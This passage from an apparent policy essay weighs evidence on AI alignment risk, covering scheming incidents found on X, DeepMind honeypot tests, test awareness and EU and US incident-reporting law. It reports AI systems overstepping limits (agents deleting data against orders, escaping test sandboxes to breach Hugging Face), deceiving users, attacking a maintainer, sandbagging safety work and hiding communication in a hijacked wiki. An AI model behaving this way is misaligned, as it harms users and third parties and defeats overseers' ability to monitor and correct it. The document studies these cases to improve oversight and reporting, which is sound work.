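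They also doubt that people would learn much from a warning. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and redesign it. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened. This is the same attribution problem described in earlier sections, but much more is at stake here.

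One objection is that concealment takes skill, so weaker models with similar goals should try to hide them and fail before any model can do it well. Hubinger answers that a developer would catch a model that hides its deception poorly during training and would not release it. But catching the model would warn the developer, whether or not the case met Hubinger's definition of a warning shot, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a warning.

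Another objection is that AI systems may differ more than Hubinger expects. If two companies train the same model further for different jobs, one version might end up aligned and the other not. Hubinger thinks this later training mostly determines which task a general model does and leaves its underlying goals unchanged, but nobody knows how far that is true.

### Testing a theory that predicts silence

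Critics reply that this makes the theory hard to test. If a misaligned AI would behave as well as an aligned one, a decade without documented harms would not count against the theory.

The theory that misaligned systems hide their goals is hard to test, but it could still be true, and it is partly testable. It predicts an absence of recorded harm only for systems that can conceal their goals and would gain by waiting. Other misaligned systems should make visible mistakes. In the invented example below, an aligned model and a misaligned model that hides its goals and waits each have a 90% chance of leaving no record of harm, while a misaligned model that makes visible mistakes has a 10% chance.

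| Possibility | At the start | After an empty record | After reports of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Misaligned and clumsy | 25% | 4% | 75% |
| Misaligned and patient | 25% | 32% | 8% |

An empty record lowers the total chance of misalignment from 50% to 36%, so the optimists are right to find it reassuring. But the patient model is still half as likely as the aligned one, and it now accounts for nine tenths of the remaining risk.

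In this example, reports of misbehaviour raise the chance that the model is misaligned to 83%, but make it much less likely that it is waiting to misbehave later. The next model might still be waiting. Real reports would be weaker evidence, because aligned models can make mistakes that look like misbehaviour.

Researchers can also test the theory's predictions without waiting for harms to appear in the public record. If a model has a hidden goal that it will pursue when it gets an opportunity, it should sometimes do so when testers provide one.

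### 698 incidents on X

The record now contains some evidence of alignment risk, and the best-known comes from social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for cases of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They looked for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

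| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are posts that a low-cost model flagged as possibly relevant, under instructions to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored them. A score of 5 meant that there was clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and that a mundane explanation was less plausible, even if the evidence was partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and none scored 9.

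The researchers' count of 698 incidents includes both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be misaligned without being covert. For example, one agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Other cases involved deception. Over several months, the chatbot Grok gave a user ticket numbers and review times for edits to an online encyclopedia, although no such review system existed.

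Only one incident scored 8. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which included no request for anything of the kind.

Some of the incidents caused real losses. A coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submitted work. Another agent transferred about $270,000 of a cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for a tiny amount, and the currency's price fell by 60%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the more severe harms could have come from ordinary mistakes, such as a misread instruction. These losses happened in real use and were described publicly, but nobody has traced them to a difference between training and use.

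To check the scoring, two human experts each scored the same 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77, the highest of nine models.

The check on 52 posts is a reasonable test of whether the model understood the scoring rules, but it is too small to show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 1 in 400 of the screened posts, it would produce about 460 false reports, roughly half of the 895. By the rule of three, even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Screenshots can also be fake, and the researchers could not verify all of them.

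### The fivefold rise

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more complaining about AI does not explain the whole increase.

Increased use of AI agents might explain the rest. Several new agents came out during those months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw. If people gave agents 4.9 times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the rate of incidents per task did not change. At the pace of Trout and colleagues' usage index, which rose about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025, use would have grown only about 1.6-fold over four months. But that index covers all uses of advanced AI, and the use of agents may have grown much faster.

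People also choose what to post. Users of X are more likely than most people to work with coding agents, and one famous case can prompt others to share theirs. But many employees cannot publish transcripts from work, and people may not notice when a model has deceived them. The total is therefore neither a reliable count nor a rate.

The study is much better evidence that such behaviour occurs outside the laboratory and that the usual databases miss it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents in their study. This supports the explanation that harms go unrecorded, at least for failures in which someone loses an afternoon's work or a folder of photographs.

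### Honeypots at Google DeepMind

In computer security, a *honeypot* is a decoy that tempts attackers to reveal themselves. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) used honeypots to test Google's Gemini models, giving them coding tasks in software that Google's alignment researchers use. In one task, the model reviewed an upgrade to a program that monitors such models for scheming. A misaligned model would have a reason to sabotage the upgrade instead of just reviewing it, as an aligned model would.

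Google DeepMind's summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that none of the three Gemini models schemed unprompted. To check that their tests could detect scheming, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or encouraged it to act more independently. It schemed more often with these prompts than without them on every honeypot test. Without a hidden goal, only that model schemed, and only with 2 of the 10 prompts that encouraged independence.

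Trials that find no scheming are stronger evidence of safety than an empty incident database, because the researchers created opportunities to scheme and watched whether models took them. Such trials can still miss rare events. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without scheming would be compatible with up to 3,000 cases a day at a company that ran a million tasks a day.

A companion study used simulated workplaces instead of real software. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when another AI tried to provoke them. The researchers think this happened because the models played along with scenarios that seemed fictional and pursued their assigned goals too hard, ignoring limits that a person would have taken for granted. In one scenario, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cut sabotage from 6.2%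 to 0.2%.

The honeypot result is evidence against hidden goals in three particular models, but it is compatible with the incidents on X. In one incident, Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted the entire contents of a user's drive after a request to clear a cache. A model can do that by misunderstanding a request or going beyond it, without any hidden goal.

### What developers and testers disclosed

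Disclosures from organizations that hold the full logs are better evidence that the record has changed. Two such disclosures in 2026 concerned Anthropic's visa applications and the breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had intruded into other organizations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the intrusions partly to an operational security failure. A mistake in an outside company's test setup had given the models internet access. Anthropic also blames two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

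The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in its own testing. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), in a small number of runs, agents that AISI had deliberately given internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its testing by October.

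These reports avoid several weaknesses of the X study. The organizations did not have to rely on screenshots, and they had little reason to invent embarrassing failures. But the models lacked their usual safeguards against hacking, and the tests asked them to hack something. The incidents are good evidence that models will overstep limits to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that any model has a long-term goal of its own.

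### One mechanism or two

Ordinary failures matter more for alignment risk if they share a cause with goal failures. Shah and colleagues' explanation of goal misgeneralization also applies to skills. A sepsis alarm that relies on doctors' orders and an agent that runs past the coin both learned something that worked in training for the wrong reason.

A shared cause would not make the two kinds of failure equally common. The CoinRun agent could still avoid obstacles when its goal failed to generalize, so a system can get better at its job without its goals becoming safer. Counting sepsis errors is a poor way to estimate how often this happens. Testing whether alignment training works in situations it did not cover is more useful.

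The evidence on whether alignment training generalizes is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, so the training generalized to a very different task. But models trained directly on cases like those in the test improved only on that test and did no better in separate audits.

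Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

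Lindsey's pessimism may be justified despite this success, because Chen and colleagues worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Developers may be good at removing a problem once they have a test for it, but much worse at preventing one that nobody has thought to test for. This resembles the ordinary problem of distribution shift, which is a modest reason to think the two kinds of failure are related.

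### Rarer or better hidden

People also disagree about what happens as models improve. Optimists expect failures to become rarer, which fits the drop in incidents per unit of use that Trout and colleagues found. A better model is less likely to misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder.

Tests for scheming suggest the opposite. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) that more capable models schemed more often and in more sophisticated ways, although the rates varied greatly between tasks. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini's tendency to pursue its goals too hard seemed to grow with capability.

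More capable models may also leave less evidence. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the optimists' argument from readable reasoning, because a clean transcript is less reassuring if the model left more of its reasoning unwritten. Deliberately poor work also becomes harder to notice, as OpenAI found when Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research.

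Both trends could be real, since models may stop making most of their clumsy mistakes as they improve, while their remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to detect. In the earlier formula for visible cases, the number of harms and the share that people record would then both fall, so a shrinking list of incidents could not show how much of the decline came from fewer harms.

### Whether tests can replace field records

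The thin public record would matter much less if laboratory tests reliably predicted how models behave in real use. The main doubt about these tests is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

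That figure is worrying only if the model behaves better when it suspects a test and suspects one less often in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.3%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use will be about 4.5%, or fifteen times the measured rate. But if it suspects a test just as often in real use, the testers' figure will be correct.

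Models sometimes mistake real use for a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several cases on X, including one in which Gemini treated a genuine request as a role-play in its written reasoning. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse. In Google DeepMind's simulations, Gemini usually acted more safely when it recognized a test, but sometimes it concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and misbehaved to pass.

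The honeypots rarely triggered test awareness in Gemini because the tasks were effectively real work. In the discussion under *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a reader pointed out that AISI had found much higher test awareness in similar experiments. One of the DeepMind researchers suggested that this was because AISI had adapted outside software to resemble Anthropic's, whereas DeepMind used Google's own, and because Claude models are more aware of tests than Gemini models. Realistic tests can therefore reduce test awareness, but a result for one company's models does not carry over to another's.

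Unlike laboratory tests, field records describe real situations, including ones no tester would have invented, but they rarely include the number of tasks that went well. Developers' logs contain both the real situations and the successes, so a careful search of them could reveal more than either laboratory tests or social media posts.

### How far each position should move

The optimists should become less confident that deployed models stay within their instructions. Until 2025 they could argue that serious unauthorized actions were almost unknown, but after the disclosures of 2026 that argument no longer holds. They have less reason to change their minds about hidden hostile goals. The DeepMind result should make such goals seem somewhat less likely in the Gemini models it covers. For AI in general, the change should be small, perhaps less than a factor of two in the odds, because of the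 doubts about rare events and other companies' models.

Failures of AI agents are informative about alignment risk because they now include competent work towards ends that nobody approved. Failures of narrow systems, such as loan models and sepsis alarms, may still be uninformative, though the mixed evidence on alignment training slightly supports the view that ordinary failures and goal failures are related.

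Those who expect no warning signs until late in AI development should be slightly less confident. Lindsey writes that recent AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and people caught those attempts. If more such cases cause obvious harm in real use, Hubinger's forecast that deception will come without a warning shot will have been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug, but in 2026 AISI paused tests, OpenAI paused training and the White House demanded disclosure. Their central claim concerns systems far more capable than today's, so the present record hardly affects it.

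The record now contains evidence of alignment risk, and the best of it comes from the developers' own reports. It is much less certain that scheming is increasing. A 4.9-fold rise in incidents on X could occur whether the rate of misbehaviour per task is rising, steady or falling, and only the companies that run the agents have the data to determine which.

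## What current reporting rules require

No law requires companies that run AI agents to publish how often those agents misbehave. Existing rules require a report after a particular kind of event, so someone has to notice the event first. These are the main rules in the EU and the US as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
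| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Possible link to a death or serious injury, or (for manufacturers) a dangerous malfunction | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | FDA or manufacturer | Individual reports |
| NHTSA crash order | Carmakers and driverless operators | A crash with the system on | 5 days if serious, monthly if minor | NHTSA | Individual crashes, partly redacted |
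| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authorities | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office | Nothing required |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
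| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier AI developers | The same as in California | 72 hours | State financial regulator | No individual reports |
| US federal practices | Developers who volunteer | A "control incident" or near miss | None | Three federal agencies | Nothing required |

Only the device and crash rules routinely show the public individual cases.

### Devices and cars

Under the FDA's medical device reporting rule, a manufacturer must report to the agency within 30 days of learning anything that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but serious injuries usually only to the manufacturer. They don't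 have to report malfunctions.

A separate FDA rule gives manufacturers ten working days to report that they have corrected or withdrawn a device to reduce a risk to health. A recall can therefore become public without an earlier problem report. This may explain some of the 22 recalled AI devices for which Ren and colleagues found no such report.

These rules apply only to products that the law treats as medical devices. US law exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions, and Epic sold its sepsis tool without FDA clearance. A hospital can therefore depend on a program whose failures nobody has to report to the FDA.

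For cars, NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and last substantially revised in June 2025, requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days, including those that kill someone or set off an airbag. Companies don't have to work out the cause first, so they cannot avoid reporting a crash by blaming the other driver. Tesla's redactions limit what readers can learn from the published reports, but the crashes are still listed.

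The order still requires reports only of crashes. The three Waymo cars that entered the construction closure on Route 101 apparently hit nothing, so the order would not have required a report about them.

### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

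Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, explains that providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They have at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone died, and 2 in the most serious cases. They may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

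Article 73 requires a causal link, which makes it much weaker than the US crash order for harms that are hard to trace. A carmaker must report a crash without first establishing its cause, while a credit-scoring company must report a harm only once it has some reason to think its model caused it. For medical devices, the Act mostly leaves injuries to the EU's older device law and adds a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

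Most companies probably do not have to follow Article 73 yet. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. They would take effect by December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament and national governments backed those dates in 2026.

Article 55 already requires incident reporting for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their providers must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures and report both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

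A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act's definition does not explicitly mention cybersecurity breaches, so signatories have a clearer duty to report them than other providers do.

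Companies that ignore these duties for general-purpose models risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* gives the same maximum for high-risk systems and notes that authorities may also publish their enforcement actions.

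The rules do not require the reports to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues add that Article 73 and Article 55 reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has to combine them. A national authority could therefore record a flaw in a language model as a hiring problem while the AI Office records the same flaw as a model problem, without anyone connecting the two.

Few other places have comparable rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted only the EU, California and New York. They may have left out China because they do not consider its rules specific to AI.

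### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which take the most computing power to train. A hospital or lender that runs its own small model has no duties under the law. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

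All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category requires no injury. It covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would often have to investigate an incident thoroughly to find out whether it met all of these conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that such a rule requires developers to already have the information that a report is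 meant to produce.

Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws also require little more in a report than a date and a brief summary, which is far too little to identify a generalization failure.

### What Washington asks for

Congress has not created a general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a patchwork of older laws that may apply after something has gone wrong. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaked, no investor or consumer was harmed, and no industry rule applies.

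In October 2026, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. A few weeks earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal duty to disclose, and a White House announcement does not create one.

The practical instructions came from NIST, the government's standards institute, together with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Their voluntary guidance, as Hoefer describes it, uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight. An event can count even if it affected no one outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause.

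This is the only AI-specific rule in the table that explicitly covers near misses. The guidance also recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. These steps would provide much of the evidence needed to identify a generalization failure. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the reports go to the three agencies rather than the public.

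### Who reported the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which was the first to report the incident. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

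HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept it quiet, OpenAI might never have known there was anything to report. HSF Kramer adds that data protection law in the UK and EU requires organizations to report a personal data breach even if no human carried out the attack. That duty helps outsiders only if the victim finds the breach and personal data were involved. The summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that no customer data was stolen.

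Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the breach below SB 53's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena had already called the question arguable. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident did not apply because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. The fourth was uncertain because it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish their task. The hardest condition to meet was that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

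State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill. In August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue on the legal site Lawfare that the AI Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Coverage depends largely on which model is involved, because Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that one of the models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. But according to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that the model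 chiefly responsible was an unreleased internal one. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report.

The Commission has not accepted that argument. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. It probably also leaves too much uncertainty for a developer deciding whether to report within five days.

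### Reports nobody can see

It is hard to find out from outside whether a company has reported an incident. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web, citing Reuters, states that OpenAI filed a report about this and that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, states that OpenAI did not report the incident.

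The two outlets may have read the same remarks differently. The Next Web quotes Regnier as saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", and Euractiv links to its own earlier story with that phrase in the title. Regnier could have been talking about the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI could have filed another one later. A public list of reports, even one with only dates and company names, would settle the matter.

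Euractiv focuses on a third incident, in which OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is not obviously wrong, since the law does not clearly state how serious an incident has to be.

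The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for more information, having judged the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On the record, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

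The outcome of the investigations may depend on the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers think it covers testing, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act will not apply to developers' most capable models while the developers are only testing them, which is also when those models may have the fewest safeguards.

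### Three failures under the rules

The rules produce very different records for a hospital alarm that slowly gets worse, a lending model that wrongly refuses a new group of applicants, and an agent that acts outside its test.

| Failure | Would anyone have to report it? | Would it become public? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital alarm | Only if someone notices the decline or suspects the alarm in a particular case, and the alarm is legally a medical device | Yes, if a report reaches the FDA, but probably as a "malfunction" |
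| Lending model | Not in the US. In the EU, only once Article 73 applies and someone finds a breach of fundamental rights | Probably not |
| AI agent | Perhaps in the EU. In the US, usually not, unless it causes serious harm or exposes personal data | Only if the developer, the victim or an outsider reveals it |

In the earlier example, the hospital's sepsis deaths rise from 150 to 170 a year after its patient population changes. Sepsis kills many people who receive good care, so no doctor has a particular reason to blame the alarm for any one of the 170 deaths, and the manufacturer's 30-day reporting period never begins.

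A manufacturer's reporting duties could begin if it compared the alarm's recent accuracy with its specifications and found that it fell short, because the FDA's definition of a malfunction includes failing to meet specifications. But the reporting rule covers only what a manufacturer learns and does not require it to make that comparison. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after a sale, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how. A provider could check the alarm's average accuracy across all its hospitals and miss the decline in one of them.

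The lending model's failure is even less likely to leave a record. In the earlier example, the lender turned away many creditworthy newcomers to the country, but its default rate didn't change, so nothing in its ordinary figures would prompt a report. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons, but the lender could accurately cite a short credit history without disclosing that a short history had stopped predicting default.

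Under Article 73, the lender's software supplier would have to report the refusals if they broke EU discrimination law. Wrongly refusing people with short credit histories is not automatically illegal, though it could be indirect discrimination if most of them were foreign. Someone would have to compare the refusals by origin and find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid. The AI Office has a tool for complaints about AI systems and models that it supervises (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but applicants who don't suspect a problem will not use it.

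Lawmakers have thought most about the agent case, but the binding rules still mostly don't cover it. Anthropic's 20 visa applications hurt nobody, so they would fall outside the harm-based categories in California's law. The remaining category would require evidence of deception and of catastrophic risk. In the EU, a few incomplete forms would hardly count as serious harm. The applications do resemble a control incident under the federal guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and came out only after Anthropic had disclosed them.

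Several such cases became public anyway, because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, outside researchers investigated the wiki and RubyGems, and Anthropic searched its own logs. None of these disclosures depended on a government publishing a mandatory report.

Reporting deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident would not have prevented the delay that angered the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found its model's false tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, more than two months after the tip. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, the company would still have been roughly on time.

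## Changes that would make the record informative

Besides setting reporting deadlines, better rules would need to require companies to look for failures, keep the evidence that explains them, give investigators data they can compare, and make the results public.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research group GovAI, makes seven recommendations.

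| Recommendation | Main obstacle it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Selection |
| Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use | Selection |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Attribution |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Attribution |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Attribution |
| Pilot safe harbours (legal protection) for candid, early reports | Secrecy |
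| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Secrecy |

These recommendations suit incidents like the 2026 escapes of AI agents from tests. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents had broken in when it disclosed the breach. But the recommendations don't address missing comparisons, and because they concern frontier developers, they would do little about a hospital's alarm or a lender's model.

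### Reports of near misses

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim draw on nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They identify seven choices in designing a reporting system: its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. They do not recommend a single design for all cases.

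Wei and Heim favour collecting near misses because there are so many of them. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses can be 300 times as common as harmful events.

Suppose a medical device causes one injury and 300 near misses a year, and an update doubles both rates. Two injuries instead of one could easily be chance, but a regulator would soon notice 50 near misses a month instead of 25. Near misses are a useful guide to injuries only if the two have similar causes.

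The federal crash order apparently did not cover the Waymo cars that entered the closure on Route 101, but a near-miss rule would have covered them too. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries have formal systems for tracking near misses, but no such system is widely used for AI.

The definition of a reportable event has to be hard to evade. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

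California's reporting rule covers a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows greater catastrophic risk, which leaves similar room for argument. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever a model deceives its developer and, even without deception, when an event reveals unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They would also cover models that developers use only internally. A simple trigger might be any action outside the environment that the developer had authorized, whatever the model's apparent motive.

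### Looking for failures

A rule requiring people to report near misses would not help much with a lending model that wrongly refuses newcomers, because nobody sees an event to report. To find these errors, someone has to check a sample of the model's decisions.

Such checks have found many harms that US hospitals missed. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 770 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. It then asked hospitals about 266 of these events, and 154 hospitals answered, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The hospitals' own incident and surveillance systems had missed 49% of the events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* notes that hospitals also failed to investigate some of the events they had captured.

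A legal duty to report harm does not guarantee a report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* finds that hospitals had definitely captured 94 of 266 patient harm events (35%). Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 to an outside authority, and they reported five. If hospitals captured reportable events as often as others, only about 12% of reportable events reached an authority, or 17% if hospitals also captured every event whose status was unclear. Fifteen events are too few for a precise estimate.

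A regulator could choose 30 hospitals at random from the 1,000 that use an AI alarm and have auditors compare the alarm's scores with what happened to the patients. This would find failures that nobody had complained about. It could also measure the recording probability, which is otherwise hard to estimate. If the auditors found 40 patients the alarm had harmed, and only two of those cases were already in the public record, the recording probability would be about 5%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to 17%.

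The regulator should set a minimum amount of searching, so that developers cannot look safer by searching less. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same incentive when a reporting duty depends on a company's own risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment.

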